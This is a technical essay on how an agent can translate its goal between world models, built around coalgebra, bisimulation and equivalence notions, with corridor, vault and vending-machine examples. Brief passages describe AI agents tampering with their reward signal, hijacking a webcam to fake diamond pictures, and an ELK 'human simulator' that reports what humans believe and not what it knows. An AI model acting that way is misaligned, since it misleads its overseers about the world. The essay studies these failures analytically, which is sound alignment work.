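The simplest types of system have next states that are certain, possible or probable. *A hierarchy of probabilistic system types* (Bartels, Sokolova and de Vink, 2004) orders the types in the literature by how much they can express. One type is at least as expressive as another if some mapping turns every system of the second type into a system of the first, with two states bisimilar afterwards exactly when they were bisimilar before. A natural transformation that is one-to-one on every set usually provides such a mapping. *A Formalized Hierarchy of Probabilistic System Types* (Hölzl, Lochbihler and Traytel) rebuilds the hierarchy in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, with 14 types and 25 arrows between them. Mahadevan recommends the same family of types as models for reinforcement learning.

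In the most general type of system in the hierarchy, a one-step behaviour is a set of probability distributions over sets of steps. One could therefore defend premise 1 by proposing that every agent be built with this type from the start, so that it never needs to change type, at least within this family.

Using the top type creates a problem, because a model can be converted to it in more than one way. Hölzl and colleagues note this for alternating systems, in which each state either takes a random step or has a set of possible steps. Suppose a state can move to u or v, with no probabilities attached. The top type allows such a choice both before and after the random part. The first conversion represents the choice as two distributions, one giving probability 1 to {u} and the other giving probability 1 to {v}. The second represents it as a single distribution giving probability 1 to {u,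 v}. Both conversions are natural and one-to-one. But if u and v behave differently, the state produced by the first conversion is not equivalent to the state produced by the second. An agent that used one conversion for its old model and the other for its new model would fail to recognise an unchanged model as the same.

A richer common type also produces fewer matches. The simplest type that includes both possibilities and probabilities has sets of distributions as its one-step behaviours. A set of possible next states becomes a set of certain outcomes, and a distribution p becomes the set {p}. Neither conversion loses information. But "u or v" becomes a set of two certain outcomes, while an even chance of u and v becomes a set containing one distribution, so the two never match. Only states whose next step is certain in both models can match. Keeping only the support of each distribution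 matches many more states because it discards the probabilities.

Outside the hierarchy, there may be no type of system that can encode all the others. Peressotti shows that no single choice of labels and weights can encode all weighted transition systems, a broad class in which each transition carries a label and a weight such as a cost or a rate. The obstacle is size, so it would not affect an agent whose models are all countable.

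The machine check also found an error in the original hierarchy. Vardi systems allow either a set of possible steps or a distribution over steps, and make no distinction between a one-member set and a certain outcome. Hölzl and colleagues proved that bisimilarity is not an equivalence relation for these systems. A set of two steps can be bisimilar to a single certain step, and that step can be bisimilar to a random one, but the set and the random step are not bisimilar. They therefore removed two arrows that led from Vardi systems to more general types. The argument about goals avoids this problem because it uses behavioural equivalence, for which the short proof about one-to-one conversions needs no further assumption.

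### New motors

So far the sensor and the motors have stayed the same. De Blanc mentions replacing them among the extensions he leaves to others. Suppose that the agent in the four-place corridor has the cruder sensor, which shows only "end" or "middle". It can still tell all four places apart by moving. Its goal is to stand at place 4. Then someone replaces its motors, and the new controls carry the labels 1 and 2. After some experiments the agent arrives at this model:

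| New place | Output | After motor 1 | After motor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | end | p | q |
| q | middle | p | r |
| r | middle | q | s |
| s | end | r | s |

The old type has X^{left, right} where the new one has X^{1, 2}. Abramsky proves, for sets of questions, that any function from the new set to the old one gives a natural transformation from the old type to the new. The same construction works for motors. A function g from {1, 2} to {left, right} turns m, which gives the next place for left and for right, into m ∘ g, which gives the next place for 1 and for 2.

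There are no other natural transformations from X^A to X^B. Let λ be any natural transformation between them, and let g = λ_A(id), where id is the identity function on A. For any m : A → X, applying m to the values of id gives m. By naturality, applying m to the values of g gives λ_X(m), so λ_X(m) = m ∘ g. Choosing a conversion therefore means choosing which old motor's effect each new motor has.

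For two motors there are four such functions. If both new motors correspond to the same old one, they have identical effects in the converted model, and no new place matches anything. The other two functions both succeed:

| Pairing | p | q | r | s | Place that gets utility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 is left, 2 is right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | s |
| 1 is right, 2 is left | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | p |

(A conversion could also pair the motors one way when the sensor shows "end" and the other way when it shows "middle", but then no new place matches an old one.)

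Both pairings make the old and new models isomorphic, but they send the agent to opposite ends of the corridor. Measures of closeness can't choose between them, because the behavioural distance between matched places and de Blanc's divergence are both 0 under either pairing. The homomorphism is unique within each converted type, as stated in premise 3, so the ambiguity lies entirely in the conversion. In reinforcement learning, a map that relabels actions along with states is called an MDP homomorphism. Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from coalgebra homomorphisms because it changes the interface between agent and environment.

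The original sensor, which tells the left end from the right end, would have settled the pairing. Memory would also work. If the agent was at place 4 when it lost its old motors, and nobody moved it, then it only has to identify its present place in the new model. An engineer could also read the wiring diagram. These are all good answers, but they use information that is not in the two models. For practical use, de Blanc has in mind an agent whose utilities are translated to every model before anyone turns it on. Such an agent has no memory to consult, and its programmer would have to write down the pairing.

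The same question arises when the length of a time step changes, which is another of his open problems. If the new model takes two steps for each step of the old one, an old move might correspond to the same move made twice, or to a move followed by a pause. The agent then needs a function from old actions to pairs of new actions.

### What the agent's body fixes

A defender of premise 1 can reply that we have no choice of type. The agent has certain motors and sensors, and de Blanc calls their alphabets "fixed properties of our agent's embodiment". Whatever the agent comes to believe, its actions come from A and its observations from O.

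The reply covers discoveries about the world that don't change the body, such as a longer corridor, a lamp with colours or a lamp in another building. It doesn't cover a robot that gets a new arm or a program that moves to another machine. The body also doesn't determine the rest of the functor, since the same motors and sensors are compatible with a single next state, a set of next states or a distribution over them. De Blanc avoids this difficulty by making all his models probabilistic. The table of conversions suggests that this is a sensible precaution, since deterministic models embed in the probabilistic type in only one way if each action keeps its identity.

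Quantum systems have no body to refer to, and they don't share a type with one another because the set Q of questions depends on the system. Abramsky nevertheless maps them all into one final coalgebra, which shows the strength of the reply, but the construction depends on a choice of basis for each system. A basis is a list of mutually perpendicular states, and the construction matches its members in order with those of a standard list. Within one system, two vectors then get the same behaviour exactly when they represent the same physical state.

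Comparisons between systems depend on the bases chosen for them. For example, a spin, the simplest quantum system, has the states "up" and "down" and combinations of them. In the basis of up and down, "up" behaves like the first standard state, but in the basis of the two horizontal directions, it behaves like an equal combination of the first two standard states. Abramsky remarks that in practice a system comes with a preferred basis. This is true of a physicist's description, but the physicist chose that basis.

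An agent with a body does not need this. It has a few buttons and displays, and it can model a quantum laboratory as a system of type O × (ΔX)^A, where a state consists of a quantum state and the latest reading. A classical model with some randomness has the same type, so premise 1 holds. But the agent's few questions must now correspond to some of the many questions in Q. Which quantum question corresponds to "does the thermometer show 20 degrees?" is a matter of physics, and the agent can learn the answer only as part of its new model. The goal of keeping a region at a given temperature can survive the change if a thermometer sits in that region and the goal depends only on its readings. A goal about the atoms themselves survives only to the extent that the readings reveal what the atoms do.

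## Choosing what counts as an observation

An agent can translate a goal about temperature from one model of physics to another if both models include a thermometer's readings among their outputs. Under premise 2, the choice of outputs therefore limits which goals an agent can translate, whatever its two models are.

### No outputs, or all of them

When a model has no outputs, like the Markov chains in Mahadevan's list, premise 2 allows only constant utility functions. For example, a chain of ten states has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 utility functions with values 0 and 1, and premise 2 allows only the two that are constant.

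If each state's output is the state itself, different states have different outputs, so no two are equivalent and premise 2 allows every utility function. But premise 1 requires the new model to have the same set of outputs, which is now X, the set of old states. Each new state must therefore output an old state, which gives a function from Y to X that the agent can compose U with. Whoever writes down the new model must already supply this translation.

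Most choices lie between these extremes. Adding an instrument to the outputs can separate states but never merge them, so premise 2 allows more goals. It also gives new states more ways to differ from every old state, so step 5 may assign fewer utilities.

Accurate prediction alone doesn't determine how much a model should track. Another post by Jenner, *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, considers a robot that has to catch a ball. It counts a model as good if the model's current state lets the robot predict the model's next state. The ball's position and velocity in three dimensions pass this test, ignoring the effects of air, while its coordinates on the camera image do less well. An empty model, which tracks nothing, passes perfectly, but the robot can't use it to tell whether it has caught the ball. Jenner concludes that the objective must determine the minimum a model has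 to track. John Wentworth's stricter test requires the model to predict the next state of the world itself, which excludes the empty model without mentioning an objective. However, Jenner notes that many systems pass this test only if the model encodes the entire state of the world.

Jenner's advice is good for someone who knows the objective and is choosing a model. An agent in an ontological crisis has an objective defined only on the old model's states. It can check that the old model tracks enough to evaluate that objective, but not that the new one does.

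### A vault that stays shut

An agent looks after a vault that may contain a painting, and its goal is for the painting to exist. The agent sees only the shut door, which it cannot open. The agent can run a cooling system or leave it off. Without cooling, the painting crumbles with probability one half at each step.

| State | Output | After cooling | After no cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| full | door shut | full | full or empty, probability ½ each |
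| empty | door shut | empty | empty |

Utility is 1 at full and 0 at empty, with a discount factor of 0.9. Starting from full, always cooling is worth 10 and never cooling is worth 1/0.55, about 1.82, so an agent that believes the vault is full has a reason to run the cooling. Yet full and empty are behaviourally equivalent. The relation that relates every state to every state is a bisimulation, because the outputs always agree and the next states are always related. No function V on behaviours fits this utility, so the argument fails at step 4, as it did for the unseen lamp. The lamp switched on and off whatever the agent did, but here the agent's actions affect whether the painting survives.

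Suppose the agent then learns that the painting may hang on either of two walls. The new states are left, right and empty, and left and right each behave under the two actions as full did. Most people would give left and right utility 1. All four homomorphisms from the new model to the old one send empty to empty, because an empty vault never changes and a full one can. But left and right can each go to either full or empty, so their utilities could be 1 and 1, 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0 and 0.

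An agent that also simplifies its models would stop representing the painting altogether. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how to simplify the simulated worlds in which people test AI agents before deployment. It describes an agent's interface as the probabilities of what the agent will observe, given what it does. Many world models generate the same interface, and merging bisimilar states never changes it. Among the models whose states hold only information about the past, there is a smallest one, unique up to renaming. Its states are classes of histories that lead to the same predictions. For the vault, every history leads to the prediction of a shut door, so the smallest model has a single state, which can't have both utility 1 and utility 0.

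### Reward as an observation

Merging bisimilar states does preserve value in reinforcement learning, but that is because researchers include the reward among the outputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the outputs are rewards, the output half of the homomorphism condition is what other researchers call reward prediction. Rosas and colleagues also allow an outcome to combine an observation with a reward.

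The effect of this choice is easy to see in the bisimulation metric, which Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, use to guide exploration. For a fixed policy, and with the weight on rewards set to 1, the distance between two states is

d(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + c W(pₓ, p_y)

Here r is the reward, pₓ is the distribution over next states from x, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the vault's reward is 1 when it is full and 0 when it is empty, and the agent always cools. Then d(full, empty) = 1 + 0.9 d(full, empty), so the distance is 10, which equals the difference in value between the two states.

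Liang and colleagues cite a general upper bound on distances in this metric, the largest difference in reward divided by 1 − c. For the vault, the bound is also 10. If the reward is the same everywhere, the bound is 0, so the distance between any two states is 0. Liu, Zang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images*, prove this for a reward that is always zero. They also explain that a network that learns to represent states by these distances can collapse them all to one point when rewards are rare.

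To avoid the collapse, Liu and colleagues also train the network to reconstruct the learned features of hidden parts of the agent's observations. Liang and colleagues replace the reward with a prediction that includes random error, and prove that the expected spread of the states is then positive even where the true reward is zero. This preserves the training signal, but the guaranteed spread comes from the random error, so it doesn't show that the separated states differ in any way the agent cares about.

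Neither remedy would help an agent in crisis, because it lacks the reward on the new model. For the vault with two walls, it would have to assign a reward to each of three new states before it could compare them with the old ones. In four of the eight ways to do this with rewards of 0 and 1, every new state behaves exactly like an old one, and these are the four translations the homomorphisms gave. So including the reward in the outputs makes the matching unique only after someone has chosen among the translations.

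### Two rooms that look the same

The vault's two states behave alike, but they still differ in the model because only one can decay. Some models lack even this difference.

Suppose two rooms, A and B, look the same to the agent's sensor. The agent can stay or cross to the other room, and its goal is to be in A. Swapping the names A and B leaves the transition table unchanged. Such a renaming is an automorphism, an isomorphism from a model to itself, and it is non-trivial if it moves at least one state.

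De Blanc demands, among other things, that the map φ depend only on the models' structure and that it be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. No rule for choosing φ can meet both demands if some model M has a non-trivial automorphism σ, meaning a symmetry that moves some state. To prove this, let both the old and the new model be M. By the second demand, the rule gives an isomorphism φ from M to itself. Now rename the states of the new model by σ, leaving the old model alone. By the first demand, the rule's map for the renamed model must send σ(y) wherever φ sent y. But renaming by σ gives back exactly the same model, so the rule must return φ again. Therefore φ(σ(y)) = φ(y) for every y. Since φ is one-to-one, σ(y) = y for every y, contradicting the assumption that σ moves some state.

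Using the identity map when an agent's model hasn't changed relies on the state labels. But an agent that learns its new model from experience gives the states whatever names its learning procedure produces, and those names don't show which states correspond to A and B.

De Blanc's numerical criterion resolves the conflict by chance. For the two rooms, both ways of pairing old and new rooms give a total mismatch of 0, while the even-handed map, which sends each new room to A or B with probability one half, gives 8 log 2, about 5.5. A search that finds the minimum therefore ends at one of the two pairings, and its random starting values determine which. The even-handed map satisfies the demand about labels, but it gives each new room a utility of one half, so the agent becomes indifferent between them.

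Premise 2 removes the conflict by excluding the goal. An automorphism is a homomorphism from the model to itself, and so is the identity. These two homomorphisms send x and σ(x) respectively to the same state, σ(x), so x and σ(x) are behaviourally equivalent by definition. Within one type, then, automorphisms only exchange equivalent states. So for any goal that premise 2 allows, it doesn't matter which isomorphism the rule picks. (The two pairings of the replaced motors were not a counterexample, because they also relabelled the actions.)

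Two states can be equivalent even if no automorphism exchanges them, as with full and empty, so premise 2 excludes more than symmetry requires. If only the names of the vault model's states change, there is exactly one isomorphism between the old and new versions, and de Blanc's criterion finds it. His method then keeps the goal of preserving the painting, which the argument from behaviour would reject, because the method compares the models' hidden states as well as their outputs.

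### Utility on percepts

One could accept premise 2 by saying that an agent's goal should concern only its percepts, as in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and chooses actions to maximise its reward. Its percepts stay the same when its hypotheses change, so its goal never needs translating.

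De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment, and a reward signal is "only a proxy for these external changes". The agent may also try to manipulate whatever system produces the signal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent has an instrumental reason to tamper with its reward process, and describes designs that remove that reason.

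Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* shows the drawback of this when the goal is about something in the world. It considers an agent meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. AIXI's hypotheses are programs whose inputs and outputs its designers understand but whose internal workings could be anything, and no general rule finds the diamonds inside an arbitrary program. AIXI can therefore maximise only functions of its sensory input. If its goal were to see pictures of diamonds, it might build a device that takes over its webcam and shows it such pictures. The designers could instead restrict the hypotheses to universes of classical atoms, so that a program can count the diamonds in any of them. But the agent would then care only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon atoms, which our universe doesn't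 contain.

Premise 2 is less vulnerable than this, because behaviour includes what the agent would see after every sequence of actions. Suppose the agent in the corridor sticks a picture of the right end over its sensor. If it then moves left, it still sees the right end, whereas moving left from place 4 would show it the middle. The two states differ in behaviour, so the goal can give them different utilities. But if a perfect simulator feeds the agent exactly the outputs that the corridor would have produced after every move it could make, then standing at the right end and seeming to stand there are equivalent. Rosas and colleagues use the same fact to simplify test environments. They think it should be possible, at least in principle, to make a compressed world that no agent, however intelligent, can distinguish from a full simulation.

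Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* develops a careful version of this position. Rewards attach to "instrumental states", which Kosoy defines by the probabilities of what the agent would observe under every possible course of action. A reward function on these states applies to every model automatically. Kosoy also requires rewards to vary continuously, and the reward of a probabilistic mixture of states to be the probability-weighted average of their rewards. The reward functions that meet these requirements are exactly those that some experiment can estimate without bias.

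Kosoy's condition is stricter than premise 2. Suppose a closed box has three possible states: it holds a coin that has landed heads, a coin that has landed tails, or a machine that will toss a coin when someone opens the box. No two of these states are behaviourally equivalent, so premise 2 allows any utilities for the three. But no experiment can distinguish the third state from an even chance of the other two. If the heads state has utility 1 and the tails state has utility 0, Kosoy's condition requires the third to have utility one half.

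Kosoy's approach avoids the crisis if designers define the goal on instrumental states from the start. If they define it on the states of one model, as de Blanc's programmer does, they still have to extend it to all instrumental states. Kosoy considers choosing the extension that changes most slowly, which is usually not unique, or the one with the shortest description. Kosoy leaves the question open, and also sees no reason for de Blanc's map to satisfy the averaging condition.

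### Utility on a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) aims to keep the goal about the world while letting the agent learn its own model. The agent finds the most probable model of its environment, with shorter programs given higher prior probability, and computes utility from that model's internal states. Designers can't know the model in advance, so they write the goal as a specification, such as a description and photographs of a person, and an algorithm looks for a structure in the learned model that fits. Hibbard's motivating example is a pair of dogs resting out of sight in the kitchen. Their owner uses a mental model to judge how happy they are, and does not want to be deceived about them.

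In Hibbard's first worked example, the environment has three binary variables, s, r and v, and the agent sees only s and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. With probability 0.99, s becomes 1 if the previous r and v differed and 0 if they agreed; otherwise it takes the opposite value. The agent earns utility 1 whenever it correctly guesses r. It can also use a "delusion box", an idea from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, which replaces its observations with values it chooses. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for its observations will use such a box. Hibbard's agent doesn't, because it can work out the next r exactly while it can see s, but with the box on, the random deviations accumulate and its guesses get worse.

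This goal satisfies premise 2. Two states that differ only in r look alike now, but they behave differently because they have very different probabilities for the next value of s. Utility can therefore depend on something that is unseen but still detectable.

The vault is a harder case for Hibbard's method. A variable for the painting makes the program longer without improving its predictions, so the agent would learn a model without it, and the specification would match nothing. Hibbard acknowledges that this can happen, and that a specification may also match several variables. In his account, an agent that finds no match either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. He thinks designers of agents for the physical world can usually make specifications flexible enough to avoid this. He may well be right about people and buildings. But the matching algorithm has to work again each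 time the model changes, so it does the translation, and Hibbard leaves its details aside.

### Experiments that nobody performs

Another reply is to extend the definition of behaviour to include what the agent would see if it could do more. For example, we could add an imaginary action, opening the vault, which shows a painting in the state full and a bare wall in the state empty. The two states are then no longer equivalent, so premise 2 allows the goal.

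This is clearly reasonable when the experiment is possible but has serious drawbacks. Kosoy describes an agent that makes paperclips in a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to see what it has made, but opening it sets the machinery moving and ruins the work. The agent must leave the shutter closed most of the time, but an experiment can still test whether there are paperclips in the box.

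When nobody can perform an experiment, someone has to decide what it would show. In the vault with two walls, opening the door might show only whether there is a painting. Then left and right both match full, and the goal translates as expected. If opening the door shows a photograph of the interior instead, left and right give different photographs. The old model didn't represent which wall the painting was on, so at least one of the two states matches nothing in it. The agent could not collect any evidence to determine which of these imaginary experiments to use. The table compares the choices of output for the vault.

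| Outputs | Are full and empty equivalent? | What the new model must contain |
|---|---|---|
| The shut door | Yes | Nothing extra |
| The door and the reward | No | A reward for each new state |
| The door and the result of opening it | No | A prediction for an experiment nobody performs |
| The old state itself | No | An old state for each new state |

Sometimes the choice of experiments settles a question of value. Arbital asks whether an agent that discovers neutrons should count carbon-14 as carbon when it makes diamonds. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but its two extra neutrons make it heavier. If the outputs include only chemical tests, the two behave alike, and premise 2 makes a diamond of carbon-14 as good as any other. If the outputs also include a precise balance, carbon-14 no longer matches the old model's carbon, and the old utility function doesn't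 determine its value. Arbital compares this to asking how much to care about chimpanzees once we know that their minds have some of the parts that human minds have.

### Whether the goal is at fault

A defender of premise 2 could also say that a goal that distinguishes between exactly similar states is defective, and that an agent loses nothing by giving it up. Kosoy offers some support for this. Suppose the vault has two switches, one that preserves the painting and one that destroys it, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It only ever sees the shut door, so it can never find out. The best policy under one hypothesis is the worst under the other. Kosoy regards rewards of this kind as pathological, like caring about a being whose existence would make no observable difference.

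But a goal can guide action even if the agent can't learn whether it has succeeded. If the agent thinks the left switch is 90 percent likely to preserve the painting, it should press that switch. Kosoy shows more generally that replacing an imperceptible reward with its expected value, given what the agent knows, leaves expected utility unchanged. The agent does lose the guarantee that it will eventually do as well as an agent that knew the truth.

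Many ordinary human goals depend on variables in a person's world model that the person may never be able to check by observation. Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* notes that people value the happiness of others they will never meet, and want those others to be happy, not merely to seem happy. Such values can also refer to things that don't exist, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts. Kosoy raises a similar difficulty about death. A bodyguard robot might reasonably block a bullet with its own body. If the robot observes nothing after its destruction, all states after that point are the same instrumental state, whether the person lives or dies. A reward on instrumental states then can't give the robot a reason to sacrifice itself for the person's sake.

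These examples make it hard to accept that a goal is defective merely because its object is out of sight. It is more plausible that the goal in the two-room example is defective, because only the utility distinguishes A from B in that model, whereas the vault model at least represents a painting that can decay.

### Memory

People sometimes care about one of two exactly similar things, usually because of its past. Someone who wants their own wedding ring back won't be satisfied with a perfect copy. An agent could likewise care about one of the two rooms. If it starts in A and counts its crossings, it knows it is in A whenever the count is even. As with the replaced motors, knowing where it is when it adopts a new model then determines which isomorphism to use.

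For this to satisfy premise 2, the count has to be among the outputs. Adding it to the hidden state isn't enough, because states that differ only in a hidden count still behave alike. Treating the count as an output seems fair, since an agent can usually consult its own memory. But the goal then depends on the remembered count. An agent that miscounts once will prefer the wrong room from then on and never find out, and anyone who edits its memory changes what it pursues.

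Kosoy calls rewards that depend on the agent's whole history as well as on the present state "semi-instrumental". An agent can estimate such a reward only while it remembers that history. For any policy and any prior, some semi-instrumental reward makes that policy optimal, so allowing all of them would do little to clarify what it means to pursue a goal.

Memory also helps only if something in the agent's past distinguishes the relevant states. Suppose a hall has a door that leads at random into one of two similar rooms, and only one of the rooms has value. The automorphism that swaps the rooms leaves the hall unchanged, so knowing that it is in the hall doesn't help the agent tell the rooms apart. Remembering past visits doesn't help either, because the agent never knew which room it had entered.

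Someone else's past observations might still identify what the agent values. Arbital suggests identifying diamonds as whatever caused certain labelled pictures of diamonds, and the owner could likewise photograph the valued room. This requires hypotheses that represent causes explicitly, which arbitrary programs don't. The pictures may also have several candidate causes, in which case Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers. But the agent must first find its programmers in the new model, which may be hard if the old model described them as made of carbon atoms and the new one contains only quantum fields.

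## Choosing which maps between models count

Two people who agree on the type of system and its outputs can still disagree about which states match, because the matching also depends on which maps between models they allow. Premise 3 allows only homomorphisms. A looser or stricter class of maps changes what "same behaviour" means, so a goal may translate differently or not at all.

### Two vending machines

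Two vending machines sell tea and coffee. At the open machine, the buyer pays and then presses the button for either drink. The settled machine fixes the drink when the buyer pays, so only one button works afterwards, and the buyer has no say in which.

Here a one-step behaviour is a finite set of pairs, each made of an action and a next state. Computer scientists call a system with this kind of behaviour a labelled transition system.

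| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Open machine, unpaid | pay → open machine, paid |
| Open machine, paid | tea → finished, coffee → finished |
| Settled machine, unpaid | pay → tea only, pay → coffee only |
| Tea only | tea → finished |
| Coffee only | coffee → finished |
| Finished | nothing |

Starting unpaid, both machines allow the same four sequences of actions: nothing, pay, pay then tea, and pay then coffee. No one could tell from a sales log which machine produced it. But the two unpaid states are not bisimilar. A bisimulation relating them would have to match each way of paying at one machine with a way of paying at the other, so it would have to relate the open machine's paid state to "tea only". It can't, because coffee is possible in the paid state but not in "tea only".

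Suppose a buyer values tea at 1 and coffee at 0.4, and the settled machine picks each drink half the time. The open machine is worth 1 and the settled machine 0.7. If the buyer values both drinks at 1, the machines are worth the same, unless the buyer likes choosing for its own sake. A rule that gives equal utility to states with the same sequences fits the indifferent buyer but not the one who prefers tea.

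Bisimilarity works for both buyers' goals at step 4 of the argument, since inequivalent states can still have equal utility. It works less well at step 5. If the old model contains only the open machine and the new one only the settled machine, the unpaid state of the new machine inherits no utility, even if the buyer wouldn't mind the change.

### The spectrum of equivalences

The computer scientist Rob van Glabbeek arranged many such notions of equivalence in a spectrum from trace equivalence, which compares only the possible sequences of actions, to bisimilarity. *Graded Monads and Graded Logics for the Linear Time* (Dorsch, Milius and Schröder, 2018) defines a range of them in a common framework. A third machine, the mixed machine, helps to distinguish them. After payment, it may offer both drinks, only tea or only coffee, and again the buyer cannot choose which.

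| Equivalence | What it compares | Open and settled | Open and mixed | Settled and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Possible sequences | same | same | same |
| Completed trace | Also which sequences can end with nothing more possible | same | same | same |
| Failures | Also which sets of actions may be unavailable after a sequence | different | different | same |
| Readiness | Also exactly which actions are available after a sequence | different | different | different |
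| Simulation | Whether each can match the other's steps, one at a time | different | same | different |
| Bisimilarity | Whether one relation matches steps in both directions | different | different | different |

The mixed machine simulates the open one because payment may lead to a state with both drinks. The open machine simulates the mixed one because its paid state can match whatever the mixed machine offers. Under failures, the mixed machine counts as the settled one. After payment at either machine, tea may be unavailable or coffee may be unavailable, and the extra possibility of having both adds no new refusal. (Trace equivalence is very coarse. It doesn't distinguish the open machine from one that sometimes keeps the money and gives no drink, although completed traces do.)

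Suppose the old model contains only the open and settled machines, and the new model contains only the mixed machine. Before payment, the open machine has utility 1 and the settled machine has utility 0. Under trace equivalence, the goal fails at step 4 because it gives different utilities to equivalent states. The mixed machine gets utility 1 under simulation equivalence and 0 under failures equivalence. Under readiness equivalence or bisimilarity, it matches neither old machine, so it gets no utility value.

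The same choice determines which statements a goal may use. "Tea is available and coffee is available" depends only on which sequences are possible from a state. But "it is possible to pay and reach a state where both are available" is true of the open machine and false of the settled one, so trace equivalence doesn't preserve it. Dorsch and colleagues use a formula of this form to show that a logic for traces can't freely combine "and" with statements about later steps.

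### One framework for the whole family

Dorsch and colleagues obtain these equivalences from graded monads. For each number n and each set of states X, a graded monad gives a set Mₙ(X) of possible results of watching a system for exactly n steps. It also gives a rule for joining an n-step result to a k-step result. A natural transformation from the system's type to M₁ determines how to read a single step. Two states are equivalent if they give the same result for every n, ignoring which states the system has reached.

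For traces, a result is a set of pairs, each containing a sequence of n actions and the state reached. After two steps, the open and settled machines both give {pay tea, pay coffee}. For bisimilarity, Mₙ applies the type functor n times, so the results stay nested. The open machine gives {(pay, {tea, coffee})}, while the settled machine gives {(pay, {tea}), (pay, {coffee})}.

One can also describe the difference by equations. Write x + y for a state that can do what x does or what y does, and pay(x) for a state where payment leads to x. Trace equivalence adds the law

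pay(tea + coffee) = pay(tea) + pay(coffee)

which says outright that the open and settled machines are the same. Simulation equivalence adds only the weaker law

pay(x + y) + pay(x) = pay(x + y)

Applying this law once with x as tea and once with x as coffee turns the mixed machine into the open one. Bisimilarity adds neither law.

This is a useful account of what the equivalences have in common, but it assumes we have already chosen one. Naturality excludes rules that depend on the names of states, but it doesn't exclude any equivalence in the table. To choose one, someone has to answer the buyer's original question of whether a choice before payment is as good as a choice after it.

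An application may need a coarser equivalence than bisimilarity, even though one could argue that choosing the functor already selects bisimilarity because it fixes the homomorphisms. Forster, Schröder and colleagues (2023) make this point about applications in *Graded Semantics and Graded Logics for Eilenberg-Moore Coalgebras*, while calling behavioural equivalence the finest and "mathematically most convenient" notion. For nondeterministic automata, people usually care which words an automaton accepts, and two automata can accept the same words without being bisimilar. The standard remedy is to compare behaviour in a deterministic automaton whose states are sets of the original states. Under this construction, the settled machine moves on payment to the set {tea only, coffee only}, from which both drinks are possible, so it matches the open machine. The agent would have changed the equivalence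 by changing the type, and it would need a utility for a set of states as well as for each state in it.

Goncharov, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Relators and Notions of Simulation Revisited*, give a better argument for bisimilarity. They study relators, which extend a functor from functions to relations. A functor can have many relators, each with its own notion of simulation. They prove that the simulations include all homomorphisms and their converses, and can always be composed, exactly when the relator is a lax extension. If a lax extension is also symmetric and "normal", its notion of bisimilarity coincides with behavioural equivalence. An agent that wants to reverse and compose its matches therefore has some reason to use behavioural equivalence. But normality requires that, when states match only themselves, one-step behaviours match only if they are identical. Simulation breaks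 this rule because it lets a state with both drinks stand in for a state with only tea. Whether that substitution is acceptable again depends on what the buyer wants.

### When any function counts

Loosening the requirements on maps further soon breaks the translation. There is no homomorphism between the corridors of four and five places, so one might allow any function from the new places to the old ones that preserves outputs, or any function at all.

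| Permitted maps | Number of maps | Translations of "be at place 4" | Translations of "be at place 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphisms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Functions that preserve outputs | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| All functions | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |

Requiring maps to preserve outputs is enough to translate the goal of standing at the right end, because the sensor shows the right end. But place 3 looks the same as place 2, so the eight maps that preserve outputs turn the goal of standing at place 3 into eight different goals. If all functions count as maps, every one of the 32 utility functions on the new corridor with values 0 and 1 is a translation of the old goal, so the agent can choose any of them.

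### Translating an AI's model into a human's

Jenner's *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* considers a case where the wrong map could cause harm. An AI has its own model of the world, while its users express their goals in a human model. Applying a human goal to the AI's states requires a function t from AI states to human states. "Eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) is the research problem of obtaining the "direct translator", the t that correctly restates in human terms what the AI knows.

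Let a(w) be the AI's state when the world is in state w, and h(w) the state a human would arrive at from their own observations. It may seem natural to require

t(a(w)) = h(w)

so that the translation agrees with the human's view of the same world. Jenner observes that this yields a "human simulator", which only predicts what humans would think. Suppose the vault from the earlier example has a camera, and a thief takes the painting and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The human believes that the vault is full, so t must send the AI's state to "full" even if that state records the theft. A utility function pulled back along t would value the photograph as highly as the painting.

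Scott Viteri proposes relating the two models directly, without reference to the world. Translating the AI's state and then predicting with the human model must give the same result as predicting with the AI's model and then translating. This is the homomorphism condition for systems without outputs. Jenner objects that the translation t can describe a fictitious world that is easy for the human model to predict but may have nothing to do with the real one.

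In the vault example, the condition can rule out the honest translation. Suppose the human model is the earlier one with the cooling always on, so the painting never disappears, while in the AI's model a thief takes it with probability 0.1 at each step. The honest translation, which sends full to full and empty to empty, violates the condition because the probability of going from full to empty is 0.1 in the AI's model and 0 in the human model. Of the four functions between the two pairs of states, only the two constant ones satisfy the condition. One reports that the painting is always there, and the other that it never is. The same two functions satisfy the condition if the shut door is added as an output.

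In Jenner's third diagram, which includes the world again, t is chosen so that humans who start from the translated state make better predictions. Jenner regards this as essentially imitative generalization, an existing proposal. This approach excludes fictions that conflict with what people later observe. In the camera example, though, people keep seeing a painting, so a translation that always reports "full" predicts their next belief perfectly. Jenner thinks the remaining diagrams are variations on these three, and doubts that a simple extension will produce the direct translator, because "some important structure is still missing".

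### Any algorithm in any network

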